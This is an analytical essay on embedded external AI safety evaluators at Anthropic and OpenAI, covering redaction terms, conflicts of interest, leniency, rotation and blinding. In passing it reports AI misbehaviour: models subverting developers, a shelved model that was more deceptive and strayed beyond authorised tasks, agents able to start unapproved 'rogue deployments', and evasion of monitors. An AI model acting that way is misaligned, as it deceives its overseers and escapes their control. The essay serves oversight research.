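Anthropic announced on 15 October that it had started giving a METR team access similar to an employee's. It said it could not publish everything relevant to its safety work because some of the information would help malicious actors or competitors, so it would let outsiders see the information and publish reasoned conclusions. It is also working with SecureBio, which specialises in biological risks, and the consultancy Accenture.

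EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the six employees have company equipment, workspace and about the same access to internal tools as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. Under the reported terms, Anthropic cannot veto what METR publishes. It can require redactions within predefined categories of sensitive information, but it also decides what falls within them.

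According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October on a study of research acceleration, with the equivalent of about two and a half full-time people. They interviewed staff about fifteen times and examined internal data on benchmarks, computing power, headcount and AI use. For this study, METR had agreed to a broader redaction right, letting Anthropic remove anything not already public.

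### Four agreements at OpenAI

OpenAI signed agreements on 16 November with Apollo Research, METR, Goodfire and Transluce, a nonprofit that builds tools for examining AI systems. Under the terms, which Mowshowitz quotes, OpenAI offers the assessors "some of the same internal resources" its researchers use, depending on what each assessment needs.

Apollo Research's terms are the most detailed. Its team will test four claims: that training did not encourage models to subvert their developers, that strong tests don't bring out such behaviour, that models have not attempted it in internal use, and that monitors could detect the reasoning behind it. All four are phrased as good news for OpenAI. If evaluators are more biased when giving praise than when assigning blame, which the minimal group experiments suggest but do not establish, it would be safer to phrase the claims as bad news instead.

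Apollo Research will publish two reports. OpenAI can ask it to remove confidential information, including the evidence behind a conclusion, but not to remove findings simply because they are unfavourable. Apollo Research can explain how any deletions affect its conclusions.

Apollo Research also cannot publish anything it learns from talking to employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo Research can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo Research may say so and explain how this limits its conclusions. The rule protects OpenAI from gossip and misunderstandings, but it weakens one of the best arguments for embedding, that staff tell insiders about faults that appear in no document. In Burt's survey, office workers were much more willing to tell an internal auditor about the passwords under the keyboards. Under Apollo Research's terms, evaluators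 could publish a tip like that from an engineer only if OpenAI confirmed it or they found the passwords themselves.

The assessors have different payment policies. Apollo Research's *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025) says that the organisation generally asks clients to pay a fair market price. Apollo refuses pay that depends on the result and keeps staff with a financial interest in a company off that company's evaluation. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* says that METR takes no compensation for its risk assessments.

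Goodfire, which studies the inner workings of models, will mainly report to OpenAI's own researchers, who will use its findings to make improvements. Mowshowitz thinks this looks a lot like contract work. He also cites a report by The Information that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire declined. Turning down that much money suggests that Goodfire is not desperate to please OpenAI, but a possible sale at that price is still a far larger stake than any auditor in the experiments had.

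METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far, including failures that OpenAI's own tests may have missed. It can set its own priorities within the agreed access. The subject follows from the October review, which found that nobody was monitoring such runs. The two organisations have also provisionally agreed on another test of the monitors.

The engagements have grown quickly:

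| Engagement | Staff | Time on site | Person-weeks, if full-time |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic, March | 1 | 3 weeks | 3 |
| METR and Redwood Research at OpenAI, published in October | 2 | 3 weeks | 6 |
| METR at Anthropic, August to October | About 2.5 | 11 weeks | About 28 |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI, from November | 6 | 4 months | About 100 |

More time should mean more thorough testing. It also means that individual evaluators spend months rather than weeks with the same people.

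### Findings the hosts would not have chosen

METR reported vulnerabilities at both companies, so the engagements with published results were not whitewashes. In May, METR also reviewed the section on automated research in Anthropic's February risk report and wrote: "We do not think the report adequately supports its conclusion." Besides the flaws in the staff survey, it objected that Anthropic had overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly speed up research before fully automating it. METR wrote this review from outside, so it gives some idea of how METR judged the company before embedding evaluators there.

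The equivalent review of the August risk report resulted from the work inside Anthropic and was at least as awkward for the company. Anthropic had told the public that AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa (2026) compares this statement with the private version that METR read.

*Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* reports that the private version put the central estimate just below two. Anthropic thought that estimate was more likely too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

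No outsider could have made this criticism, because making it required reading both versions. This is the clearest case so far of deep access leading to a harsher report.

The factor of two mattered because Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold for AI-accelerated progress. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the early warning threshold. Five days later, Anthropic stated in its amended S-1 securities filing (November 2026) that it had met its threshold. Anthropic said it was relying on what it expected from future models rather than what it had observed in current ones, so it did not quite concede that METR had been right about July.

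In its main study, METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, although METR would not have been surprised by 1.3 or 3 times. Bot Mutiny reports that on Anthropic's own index of benchmark scores, the rate was 1.9 times the earlier one, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. When METR included models from all developers, the estimate fell to 1.4. METR said this might be because the index understated Anthropic's earlier scores, or because Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than its competitors do. METR led with the higher figure, though a reviewer who wanted to reassure the public could have led with 1.4.

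It is less clear that Anthropic would have preferred the lower figure. Rapid acceleration is bad news for safety, but Anthropic was preparing to sell shares, and investors may be pleased that its models are improving twice as fast as before. Because a host could welcome either answer, findings about acceleration are a poor test of whether embedded evaluators are lenient. Findings about a vulnerability in a monitor are a better test, because they would embarrass the company in front of any audience.

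In both its May and November reviews of Anthropic's claims about automated research, METR criticised the argument but agreed that the risk was low. That verdict could easily be correct, since a bad argument can have a true conclusion and METR had evidence of its own. But an evaluator who leaned slightly towards the developer would probably write the same kind of review, because faults in an argument are easy to demonstrate while the overall level of risk is a matter of judgement. The criticism is therefore weak evidence about whether the verdict was lenient.

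### OpenAI's staff and GPT-6.1 Astra

In 2026, an unfavourable verdict from OpenAI's own employees stopped a model release. Reuters reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (September 2026) that the company had dropped its plan to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety, said the model fell short of the company's standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developers intend. According to the Wall Street Journal, the model was more deceptive and had trouble staying within its authorised tasks.

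Internal evaluators have every tie to the developer that embedded evaluators have, and they also depend on it for salary and promotion. OpenAI did not release the model, so those ties do not always determine the verdict. The case resembles the experiment in which internal auditors were no more lenient than external ones.

The timing was also unusual because OpenAI's models had broken into another company two months earlier. Another incident would have been especially damaging, so safety staff and management had the same reason to be careful. Outsiders don't know how far below the standard the model fell. If it failed blatantly, the earlier experiments suggest that even biased evaluators would have given an honest verdict. Public evidence is also incomplete, since people hear when a model fails but not when an evaluator passes one by reading an ambiguous transcript generously.

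### METR on its own judgement calls

The best direct evidence for leniency comes from METR itself. The pilot behind its Frontier Risk Report covered Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI between mid-February and mid-March. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including their unedited reasoning, and confidential information about how it used and monitored them. METR concluded that internal agents could plausibly start a small "rogue deployment" (a set of agents running without human knowledge or permission) but could not make one hard to shut down.

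The companies had no right to approve the report, which was an improvement on earlier arrangements. They received a draft a week before publication, and METR made minor edits for accuracy or to add information. But METR disclosed that its reliance on good relationships with companies affected the design of the pilot and smaller decisions during it.

METR let companies leave silently at any point before they had approved the release of their information, and it set "a relatively high bar" for which redactions it contested. Redactions removed some interesting supporting details from the report. METR told readers about a deletion only if it considered the deletion highly relevant to the conclusions, which it acknowledged was a subjective judgment.

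METR also tried not to invite obvious comparisons between the companies, and it sometimes left out unflattering claims because, it said, they were neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant. That is a sensible editorial rule, but it would favour the companies if METR did not apply it equally to flattering claims, and METR did not say whether it had.

This is much better evidence than most outsiders get. The forensic experts in Murrie's study mostly thought they were free of allegiance, whereas METR noticed the influence and told its readers where it occurred. METR stands by its conclusions, and it may be right that the influence was confined to details. However, people tend to underestimate their own bias, as Moore's agents did, so an evaluator who has noticed some influence has probably missed some as well.

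The admission is weaker evidence about embedding. The pilot drew on one embedded exercise, at Anthropic, but otherwise METR mostly studied models and information that the companies supplied. It needed their goodwill because it had no other way to get access, and it would have needed it just as much without ever visiting an office. As a reader commented under the report, "The evaluator needs the relationship more than the company needs the evaluation." METR's statement is good evidence for dependence on the host, one of the five routes to leniency, but it doesn't show whether sharing an office makes that dependence worse.

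### The dispute over METR's independence

Gyges published the harshest critique on 16 September, four days after Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, named METR as an example of a suitable embedded evaluator. Gyges objects to METR's social ties, size, finances and lack of power.

Gyges takes the objection about social ties most seriously. METR had disclosed that some staff have strong ties to employees of AI companies. Gyges compares this with financial auditing, where an accountant who had lived with or dated the people being audited would normally have to step aside. The history of the accountant's managers would matter too. Gyges argues that METR would probably have to recuse itself under that standard.

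METR's conflict-of-interest policy is to mitigate conflicts where it can and disclose the rest in its reports. Disclosure helps, but readers must still work out how much to discount a verdict, and a phrase like "strong social ties" gives them little information. They would need to know whether the people with those ties worked on the assessment. Gyges suggests that METR hire an accounting firm to review its conflicts publicly. That seems a good idea, since the review could answer such questions without publishing details of anyone's private life.

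Gyges points out that METR has told the press it has about 35 employees, while Anthropic has thousands. METR can grow, since it announced in August that it had raised commitments of around $71 million in six months. Its size also matters for a reason Gyges does not discuss. METR's website lists at least two dozen technical staff, so six people at Anthropic would be up to a quarter of them. If Anthropic ended the arrangement, METR would have to find new work for a large part of its technical team, so the organisation has an interest in staying, whatever the six feel.

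The financial objections vary in strength. METR accepts no money from AI companies and refuses donations made by their employees or at their direction, but it does accept free tokens, which Gyges values at millions of dollars. Tokens that METR spends testing the company's own model are hardly a gift, because they are a cost of the assessment. But METR says it also uses tokens for research and engineering, and if a company withdrew those, METR would have to pay for them or do without. The free tokens are therefore in some tension with Anthropic's statement that its evaluators should not depend on it financially or operationally.

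Gyges also traces indirect funding. The charity Coefficient Giving gets most of its money from investors in Anthropic, and its former chief executive now works at Anthropic and is married to the company's president. Coefficient Giving funded a programme at the RAND Corporation, a research institute, which gave METR $10 million. Gyges suspects that everyone understood in advance where the money would end up, but admits having no proof. METR's rule about donations covers employees of AI companies but not investors, so it would not apply here. However, the connection is distant, and nobody has shown that a funder tried to influence an assessment.

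Gyges's remaining objection is that Anthropic can remove evaluators who displease it. Amodei had compared embedded evaluators to bank supervisors, but supervisors have legal power. This is the strongest part of the critique, and METR's own account of its judgement calls supports it. *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) raises the same problem, arguing that the evaluators' new independence standard does nothing to stop a developer from using future access as leverage over them. Legal power would end the threat of removal, but it would not be a complete remedy, because the examiners in Segarra's recordings had it and were still cautious with Goldman Sachs. Anthropic has promised a proposal by 15 December on how governments could support embedded evaluators, covering their funding, access and independence.

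Gyges goes too far in concluding that METR cannot be a meaningful check. He shows that METR has many reasons to be lenient but does not examine whether its assessments were lenient. Seven weeks after he wrote the critique, METR publicly disputed Anthropic's description of its own acceleration, which is a meaningful check by most standards, even if a limited one.

### When the evidence is missing

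That dispute also shows how little readers can verify. Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it wanted to remove confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". This reason is plausible, because a study of how a company speeds up its research would help its competitors, and if the race between developers is itself dangerous, publishing the details could make everyone less safe.

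Anthropic evidently did not use its redaction right to suppress an unwelcome conclusion. METR could freely share its highest-level conclusions about risk, and it published a table showing which important evidence it could and could not discuss. Some redactions were hard to describe without revealing what Anthropic had removed.

To detect leniency, though, a reader needs to see the findings, score them independently, and check whether the evaluator's scores are consistently milder. A reader who has only the conclusion can compare it with their own expectations, but any difference might come from evidence they have not seen.

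This check quickly loses power when the developer redacts findings. Suppose, hypothetically, that an assessment contains *n* findings and a reader with no ties to the developer scores each one. Two fair scorers would disagree by a random amount with a standard deviation of 1, and the evaluator is lenient by 0.3 on the same scale. The average gap between the evaluator's scores and the reader's would then be 0.3√*n* times its standard error. With 100 findings, this ratio is 3, and a one-sided test at the 5% level would detect the bias about 91% of the time. If the developer redacts 60 of the findings at random, the ratio falls to 1.9 and the chance of detection to about 60%. With only 10 findings left, the chance is about 24%.

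Anthropic removed the evidence METR had relied on most, and much of it was open to several interpretations. Professionals in the experiments showed bias when evidence was ambiguous, so a reader checking for leniency would most want to see the redacted evidence. A reader who re-scored only the public evidence might agree with METR completely and still learn nothing about how METR had interpreted the rest.

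Redaction can also protect an evaluator who never intended to hide anything. If a conclusion looks poorly supported, readers will assume that the support was redacted, even if the evaluator was simply generous. The evaluator then has less reason to fear embarrassment, and that fear may be what made King's auditors suspicious.

The right to disclose redactions helps with this, as long as evaluators use it freely. In November, METR told readers that it had lost most of its best evidence. In the pilot earlier in the year, it mentioned only deletions it considered highly relevant. A short or missing redaction notice can therefore mean either that the developer removed little or that the evaluator thought the deletions did not matter much.

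According to Brinsa, most but not all of the team in the November study estimated that progress had roughly doubled in speed. Reporting how many evaluators disagreed, and in which direction, would show readers how much of the verdict was a matter of judgement without revealing anything confidential about the developer.

### A record without a comparison group

The critical reports show that a company that hosts evaluators cannot count on their silence, but they are also consistent with mild bias. Leniency mostly affects borderline findings, and almost every engagement turns up a clear-cut problem, so a mildly lenient evaluator would publish critical reports too.

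Suppose a fair evaluator would publish at least one unfavourable finding in 95% of engagements, and a lenient one in 90%. Fair evaluators would then produce four critical reports in a row 81% of the time, and lenient ones 66% of the time. Someone who initially thought the two were equally likely should end up only about 55% confident that the evaluators were fair. The percentages are invented, but any realistic ones would give a similar answer, since both kinds of evaluator usually find something.

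A better test would compare embedded evaluators with outsiders who judged the same evidence, but no engagement has included such a group. METR has evaluated models both with and without the developer's involvement, but the two sets of evaluations differ in other ways. Of the fifteen entries on its list of model evaluations, twelve were partnerships, all with OpenAI or Anthropic. The three without company involvement all concerned Chinese models, from DeepSeek and the makers of Qwen. Any difference in tone between the two sets could come from the models, the countries or the access rather than from the relationship with the developer.

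The closest thing to a controlled comparison is METR's two reviews of Anthropic's reasoning about automated research. METR wrote the first from outside the company and the second after weeks of work inside it. If embedding had made METR noticeably softer, the second review should have been milder than the first. It was not, which is slightly reassuring. However, Anthropic's models had become much more capable in the meantime, which should have made a fair evaluator more worried, so the second review could be harsher than the first and still more lenient than the evidence deserved.

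If METR had ranked the four companies in its pilot, readers could also have checked whether those with closer ties to METR did better than the published facts justified. METR avoided comparing companies, partly for the sake of its relationships with them.

The developers also choose their evaluators. They don't necessarily choose lenient ones, because a company that wants the public to believe a favourable report has a reason to pick reputable critics. Mowshowitz, who faults OpenAI's terms, still thinks all four of its assessors were good picks. But nobody publishes a list of the evaluators a company turned down, so the record would look much the same if the companies had invited only organisations they expected to get on with.

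Some engagements may be missing from the public record. METR's pilot let any company withdraw silently after seeing where the work was heading, so the public would not have known if one had. Suppose ten companies joined such a pilot and the three with the worst results left. The published report would then give a misleading impression of the industry, even if unbiased evaluators described the other seven companies accurately.

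## Does rotating evaluators help, and what does it cost?

METR's first evaluator at Anthropic left after three weeks, but Apollo Research's team will spend four months at OpenAI, and Anthropic has promised its embedded evaluators ongoing access. People who stay that long learn how the systems fit together, which engineer to ask about a strange log, and whether the company fixed last month's fault. They may also come to identify with the company, as some auditors do with long-standing clients, or become complacent and stop checking places that were fine last time. Complacency can make a report too mild even if the evaluator would willingly report any fault they noticed.

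Rotation means replacing evaluators after a fixed time or number of assessments. It gives up some of their knowledge to limit both problems. Charnock and colleagues suggest it as a possible term of an embedding contract, but warn that it breaks continuity, that each newcomer has to learn the developer's systems, and that there may be too few evaluators to make it work.

### When the same inspector comes back

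Some inspectors return to the same site and others hand it to a colleague, so researchers can compare what familiar and unfamiliar inspectors report. *A Tale of Repetition* (Jin and Lee, 2018) found that new inspectors at Florida restaurants reported 13–18% more violations than the previous inspector had on a second visit. The study controlled for each inspector's priorities and strictness, since the new inspectors might otherwise just have been stricter. Steady improvement in the kitchens can't explain the gap either, because the new inspectors came later and would then have found fewer violations. Jin and Lee think the gap probably exists because inspectors pay more attention on a first visit.

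The effect was smaller in factory audits. *Monitoring Global Supply Chains* (Short, Toffel and Hugill, 2016) analysed 16,795 audits of working conditions at 5,819 factories in 66 countries. One large auditing company did all of these audits between 2004 and 2009, mostly at factories chosen by the brands they supplied. Audit teams reported about 4% fewer violations if any member had been to the factory before, or 6.2 instead of the average 6.5.

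Real improvement at the factories could plausibly explain why returning auditors report fewer violations. Factories had about 0.9 fewer violations at their second audit than at their first, 2.2 fewer at their third and 2.8 fewer at their fourth. A returning auditor always arrives at a later audit, so in a simple comparison the factory's progress would look like the auditor's leniency. Short and colleagues therefore compared each factory with itself and controlled for how many audits it had already had. The company chose auditors by language, availability and the need for a qualified leader, so it probably did not send familiar auditors to the better factories.

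The 4% drop with a returning auditor is modest, about half the 8% drop when the factory or its agent, rather than the brand, paid for the audit. Each extra training course taken by the best-trained member of a team was associated with 0.14 more violations found, so about two courses would offset the drop from a returning auditor. Teams with longer careers at the auditing company also found more violations, although each further year added less. An auditor who moves to another factory therefore keeps the experience that raised the count and loses only the site familiarity that lowered it.

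Counts of violations still can't show which report was right. In *Do Plant Inspections Predict Future Quality?* (2017), Ball, Siemsen and Shah instead looked at whether medical devices failed after the inspectors had left. They linked 4,767 inspections by the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to 2,863 product recalls, according to INFORMS's *Medical device recall rates linked to frequency of FDA inspector rotations* (2017). Ball told Cutting Tool Engineering that recalls are a more objective measure because they are "hard to manipulate".

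The risk of a recall was 21% higher after an investigator's second visit to a plant, and 57% higher after the third, than after the first. Verdicts from an investigator's first visit predicted later recalls well, but they became unreliable as the investigator got to know the plant.

This is more worrying than a lower count of violations, but it is not clear that leniency explains it. In the study's *Online Appendices A and B* (2017), familiarity with a plant had no significant effect on how often investigators gave the most serious verdict, but the margin of error was so wide that the odds of that verdict could have fallen by nearly a fifth with each visit. Siemsen suggests that the plants may have relaxed their own standards once they knew the investigator. A developer could do the same if its engineers learned that the embedded team always tests one monitor and never another.

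The FDA might also have sent the same investigators back to troubled plants, which would make returning investigators look unfairly bad. The researchers found that neither earlier verdicts nor recent recalls predicted repeat visits. Plants whose devices needed the strictest kind of approval did get more repeat visits, but the analysis controls for this. The 57% figure is somewhat uncertain because the data include only 171 third visits.

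The order of visits is the most useful detail for AI evaluation. In 73% of repeat visits, the investigator had also done the plant's previous inspection, and these back-to-back visits account for the higher recall risk. When someone else had inspected the plant in between, the risk was lower, by about 40% in one version of the model. Perhaps these investigators remembered the plant but could not assume that nothing had changed. The estimate comes from only 423 visits, but it suggests that giving investigators a break from a plant may help as much as removing them permanently.

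Ball and his co-authors considered two policies: never sending an investigator to the same plant twice, and never sending one twice in a row. They estimated that rotation would prevent about 100 recalls a year, a fifth of the total, for $800,000 in extra travel. That would be a cheap way to prevent recalls, at $8,000 each, if familiarity really causes them.

### Changing the partner or changing the firm

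In financial auditing, a firm can keep a client but change the partner who leads the audit, or the client can change firms. A new partner inherits the old files and a team that knows the company, while a new firm has to learn almost everything about the company but has no earlier approvals to defend.

Lennox, Wu and Zhang (2014) studied China, where the partners who sign an audit must hand it over after five years. They obtained rarely public records of the corrections auditors required before companies published their accounts. Auditors required corrections more often in the new partner's first year, as one would expect from someone seeing the accounts afresh, and also in the old partner's last year, when that partner had known the client longest. The departing partner presumably expected the successor to go through the files. Part of the benefit of rotation may therefore come before anyone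 leaves, as long as the evaluator knows that somebody competent will soon check the work.

The evidence on changing firms is less favourable. Carcello and Nagy (2004) compared American companies that regulators had accused of fraudulent reporting with similar companies that had not been accused. Fraud was more common in the first three years of an audit firm's engagement, and they found no sign that it was more common in long engagements. New auditors may have missed things because they did not yet understand the client. But American companies choose when to change firms, and a company planning a fraud has a reason to replace a thorough auditor. An auditor who suspects trouble may also resign. Fraud could therefore be more common under new firms even if changing firms does not cause it.

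Compulsory rotation removes most of that choice. Italy has required listed companies to change audit firms since 1975, and Cameran and colleagues (2015) found that the quality of reported earnings was lower in the first three years after a change than in later years. The European Union has had a similar rule since 2016, which usually limits engagements to ten years but allows extensions for companies that invite competing bids or appoint two firms jointly. The effects of the EU rule are hard to isolate because companies with long-standing auditors had until 2020 or 2023 to change, and the same law restricted the consulting work that auditors could sell to their clients.

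These results conflict less than they seem to. In Florida, at the FDA, in the factory audits and in China, one person replaced another within the same organisation, and the newcomer could use its records and methods. Carcello and Nagy and the Italian study looked at changes of the whole organisation. The studies also covered different kinds of work. A newcomer can spot a locked fire exit as well as someone who knows the site, but may need years to learn which of a bank's transactions are unusual. Finding a gap in a developer's monitoring is often more like spotting those transactions, so the restaurant and factory studies probably understate the drawbacks of rotation in AI.

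### Resident inspectors at nuclear plants

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) has had resident inspectors at nuclear plants since 1978, and its policy is to keep two at every operating plant. Their position is closer to continuous embedding than a factory auditor's is, although they have government authority.

The NRC has repeatedly lengthened how long resident inspectors may stay at a site. In the 1990s they had to leave after five years. The NRC thought this limit "appears to have contributed to maintaining objectivity" (NRC, 1997), but it was already preparing to try seven years and wanted to balance objectivity against experience. Seven years was the general maximum in NRC (2013). In September 2025, the commission raised it to ten.

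*Staff Requirements*, the memo that announced the decision, attributed it to continued difficulty in filling the posts (Safford, 2025). Inspectors live near their plants, so the old limit made them move house at least every seven years, as Hanson (2025) pointed out in *Commissioner Hanson's Comments on SECY-25-0042* when voting for the change. According to the NRC, seven resident offices were less than 90% staffed in 2025, an improvement on earlier years.

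Neither Safford nor Hanson argued that familiarity had turned out to be harmless. In its memo, the commission told its staff to assess later how the change affected recruitment and retention, but did not ask them to assess objectivity. The same year, the NRC Office of the Inspector General (2025) reported on an investigation into inconsistent guidance about inspectors' tours and objectivity. The history is therefore good evidence that strict tour limits make inspector positions hard to staff, but little evidence about whether inspectors become lenient in their eighth year.

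The NRC also uses cheaper protections. At sites that process nuclear fuel, where the limit rose to ten years in June 2026, resident inspectors must spend at least one week a year inspecting another site to improve their objectivity (NRC, 2026). A new inspector there usually overlaps with the old one for about three months. An embedded AI evaluator could likewise spend time at another developer each year, if the two companies could agree on how to protect their secrets.

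A ten-year limit would be useless in AI, since Anthropic is only about five years old. Reactors also change slowly, so an inspector's knowledge of a plant stays useful much longer than an evaluator's knowledge of a monitoring system that engineers rewrite every few months.

### How long should an evaluator stay?

In a simple model of rotation, each new evaluator loses *L* months to learning the developer's systems, and each further month on site makes them miss or play down an extra share *b* of the faults. Over a stay of *T* months, the evaluator spends about *L*/*T* of the time learning and, through leniency and complacency, misses or plays down an average of *bT*/2 of the faults. The sum of these two losses is smallest when evaluators rotate every *T* = √(2*L*/*b*) months.

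If *L* is two months and *b* is one percentage point a month (both values are invented), the best length of stay is √(2 × 2 / 0.01) = 20 months.

| Length of stay | Lost to learning | Lost to leniency and complacency | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 months | 50% | 2% | 52% |
| 10 months | 20% | 5% | 25% |
| 20 months | 10% | 10% | 20% |
| 40 months | 5% | 20% | 25% |

Nobody has measured either number for AI evaluators, but in the model, staying half or twice as long as the ideal loses only another five points. Very short stays lose more, unless newcomers learn quickly. METR's pilot evaluator found several new vulnerabilities within three weeks, so assuming that newcomers lose two months may be too pessimistic, at least for a narrow task. If they lost only two weeks, the best stay would be about ten months.

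Rotation also loses less expertise when systems change quickly. When a developer replaces its monitoring system, a veteran evaluator has to learn the new one too. The newcomer then mostly lacks knowledge of people and past decisions, and a good handover can pass on some of that.

The model may be wrong about the timing, though. It assumes that the problem grows gradually, while inspectors in Florida reported less by their second visit. If much of the benefit comes from seeing something for the first time, even a ten-month limit would lose most of it. Bringing somebody new into each assessment would then be the better remedy.

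### Replacing a team or refreshing it

METR could, for example, replace all six of its employees at Anthropic once a year, replace one every two months, or keep the team and add a newcomer for three weeks before each report. Charnock and colleagues recommend publishing at least quarterly, so the last option would need at least four newcomers a year. If a permanent replacement takes two months to become useful, the options compare as follows.

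| Arrangement | New people a year | Work lost or added a year | Newcomers at one time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replace the whole team yearly | 6 | 12 person-months lost | All 6, for two months |
| Replace one person every two months | 6 | 12 person-months lost | Always 1 |
| Add one newcomer to each quarterly report | 4 | 12 person-weeks added | 1, for three weeks |

Replacing everyone at once is the most thorough way to break up friendships, but for two months nobody on the team would know the systems well. A developer that wanted to make a questionable change could make it then. METR also has only about two dozen technical staff, so within four years it could run out of people who had never worked at Anthropic, even if it sent nobody to OpenAI.

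Staggered replacement takes as much learning time but avoids the gap. Five people who know the systems can train the sixth, and each departing evaluator knows, as the Chinese audit partners did, that a successor will soon review the work. However, the newcomer joins a team with settled opinions about what is worth testing. In the factory audits, Short and colleagues counted a team as familiar if even one member had been there before, and the drop in reported violations was much the same when they looked only at teams of two or more. Some of these familiar teams contained no newcomers, so this does not prove that a newcomer makes no difference, but it is a reason not to expect too much from adding just one.

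Adding a newcomer to each report would take about 4% of the working time of six full-time people. METR's pilot found real faults in three weeks, which is too short a time to make many friends. The newcomer should choose some tests before hearing what the team usually does, because otherwise the team will pass on its blind spots along with its knowledge. When rotation is impractical, Charnock and colleagues suggest periodic reviews of the findings by staff who are not embedded, which would take even less time. These reviewers could question a generous severity rating, but would struggle to notice that nobody had tried a particular attack.

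The best arrangement is probably to combine the newcomer with slow, staggered replacement over a year or two. Former team members could then review the work from outside, and unlike most of their colleagues, they would know where to look. They could also return after a break, which was associated with fewer recalls at the device plants. The drawback is that more people would know how to get past the developer's monitors, and the developer will reasonably want to limit where those people can work next.

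None of this changes the evaluation organisation's own position. A new METR employee depends on Anthropic's goodwill as much as the last one did, and may already have friends there. Rotating organisations would address some of that dependence. California, for example, requires businesses to change their greenhouse gas emissions verifier every six years. But only a handful of organisations are qualified to evaluate AI, and the auditing evidence suggests that a new one would miss more at first. A developer could also use rotation as a pretext for removing a strict evaluator, unless the contract fixes the date of the change in advance and lets somebody other than the developer choose the successor. Bringing in each quarter's new evaluator from a rival organisation would provide some outside scrutiny while keeping the existing team.

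## Which parts of a safety assessment can be blinded?

Blinding hides facts that could bias a person's judgement, such as which company built a model, whereas rotation replaces the person. Medical researchers have relied on blinding since around 1950, so the best evidence about its effects comes from clinical trials.

### What changes when assessors know the treatment

In a clinical trial, some patients receive a new treatment and a control group receives a placebo or other care. Assessors then judge how each patient is doing, for example whether a wound has healed. A blinded assessor does not know which patients received the new treatment.

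*Observer bias in randomised clinical trials with binary outcomes* (Hróbjartsson, Thomsen and colleagues, 2012) covers 21 trials in which blinded and unblinded assessors judged the same outcome, mostly in the same patients. It compares the two sets of judgements using odds ratios.

Suppose 100 patients receive a treatment and 100 control patients do not. A blinded assessor finds unhealed wounds in 40 treated patients and 50 control patients. The odds of failure are 40/60 = 0.67 with the treatment and 50/50 = 1 without it, so the odds ratio is 0.67. An unblinded assessor finds the same 50 failures in the control group but only 30 among the treated patients, which gives an odds ratio of 0.43. Since 0.43 / 0.67 = 0.64, the unblinded assessor's odds ratio is 36% smaller, which makes the treatment look better than it is.

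The average ratio across the 21 trials was also 0.64, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.43 to 0.96. In the example, the two assessors disagree about only 10 of the 200 patients. In the real trials, reclassifying a median of 3% of patients would have removed the bias. AI evaluators often check their grading by having two people score the same transcripts, but high agreement would not rule out a bias that affects so few cases.

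Some of the gap may have other causes. Unblinded assessors recorded 35% fewer failures than blinded ones among treated patients, but they also recorded 18% fewer in the control group, where they had no new treatment to favour. The two kinds of assessor also sometimes had different jobs or methods. For example, one might examine a wound directly while the other saw only a photograph. Every trial had complications like these.

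*Empirical Evidence of Study Design Biases in Randomized Trials* reports that unblinded assessors exaggerated benefits by 0.23 standard deviations when they scored outcomes on a scale. Converting the ratio of 0.64 to the same units, by multiplying its logarithm by √3/π, gives about 0.25, which is slightly more than the 0.19 from minimal groups and less than the auditors' 0.37. In a batch of findings spread evenly around the threshold, a bias of 0.25 standard deviations toward leniency would cut the share rated "serious" from 50% to 40%.

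### Why a larger study found no difference

Moustgaard, Clayton and colleagues (2020), in *Impact of blinding on estimated treatment effects in randomised clinical trials*, compared trials of similar treatments with and without blinded assessors. Across 397 trials with subjective outcomes, the average ratio of effect estimates was 1.01 (95% interval 0.86 to 1.18), where 1 means no exaggeration. They expected more bias where assessors had more to judge, but the estimates went in the opposite direction, from 0.94 for the least subjective outcomes to 1.10 for the most subjective, although the differences could easily be chance.

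One study compared assessors who judged the same patients in the same trial, so the patients and the treatment can't explain why their results differ. Moustgaard and colleagues compared separate trials, which can differ in many ways besides blinding. For example, trials that test a treatment under everyday conditions may blind less often and also find smaller benefits, because patients skip doses. Those smaller benefits could cancel out the exaggeration from unblinded assessors. The researchers adjusted for several such differences, one at a time, and the result barely changed, but they couldn't adjust for unrecorded differences.

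Comparisons within a trial are good evidence that knowing the treatment can bias a judgement. They are weaker evidence about how large the bias usually is, because few trials use both blinded and unblinded assessors, and those that do may not be typical. The comparison between trials covers a much wider range of research, but it could miss a real bias.

The results also conflict less than they seem to, because both intervals include exaggerations of 4% to 14%. Hróbjartsson co-wrote both papers, and the later one still recommends blinding.

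Newer reviews mostly support the comparisons within trials. Wang, Parpia and colleagues (2024), in *Compelling evidence from meta-epidemiological studies demonstrates overestimation of effects in randomized trials*, surveyed 41 studies of bias in trials. They put the ratio for subjective outcomes at 0.69 and judged the evidence that unblinded assessors exaggerate to be of high certainty. *The impact of blinding on trial results* gives lower ratings, moderate for the evidence from within trials and low for the evidence from between trials. Blinding is therefore probably worth doing where graders use judgement, but it probably won't produce a large improvement every time.

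### Recording a judgement before hearing the explanation

Evaluators sometimes need information that might bias them, as forensic scientists do. According to *Cognitive Bias Affects Perception and Decision-Making in Simulated Facial Recognition Searches*, researchers in an early experiment gave fingerprint examiners prints they had already judged, along with a false story that the suspect had confessed or had an alibi. The examiners changed 17% of their earlier judgements. A laboratory can keep such stories from its examiners by having a case manager handle them, but an examiner eventually has to see the suspect's fingerprint.

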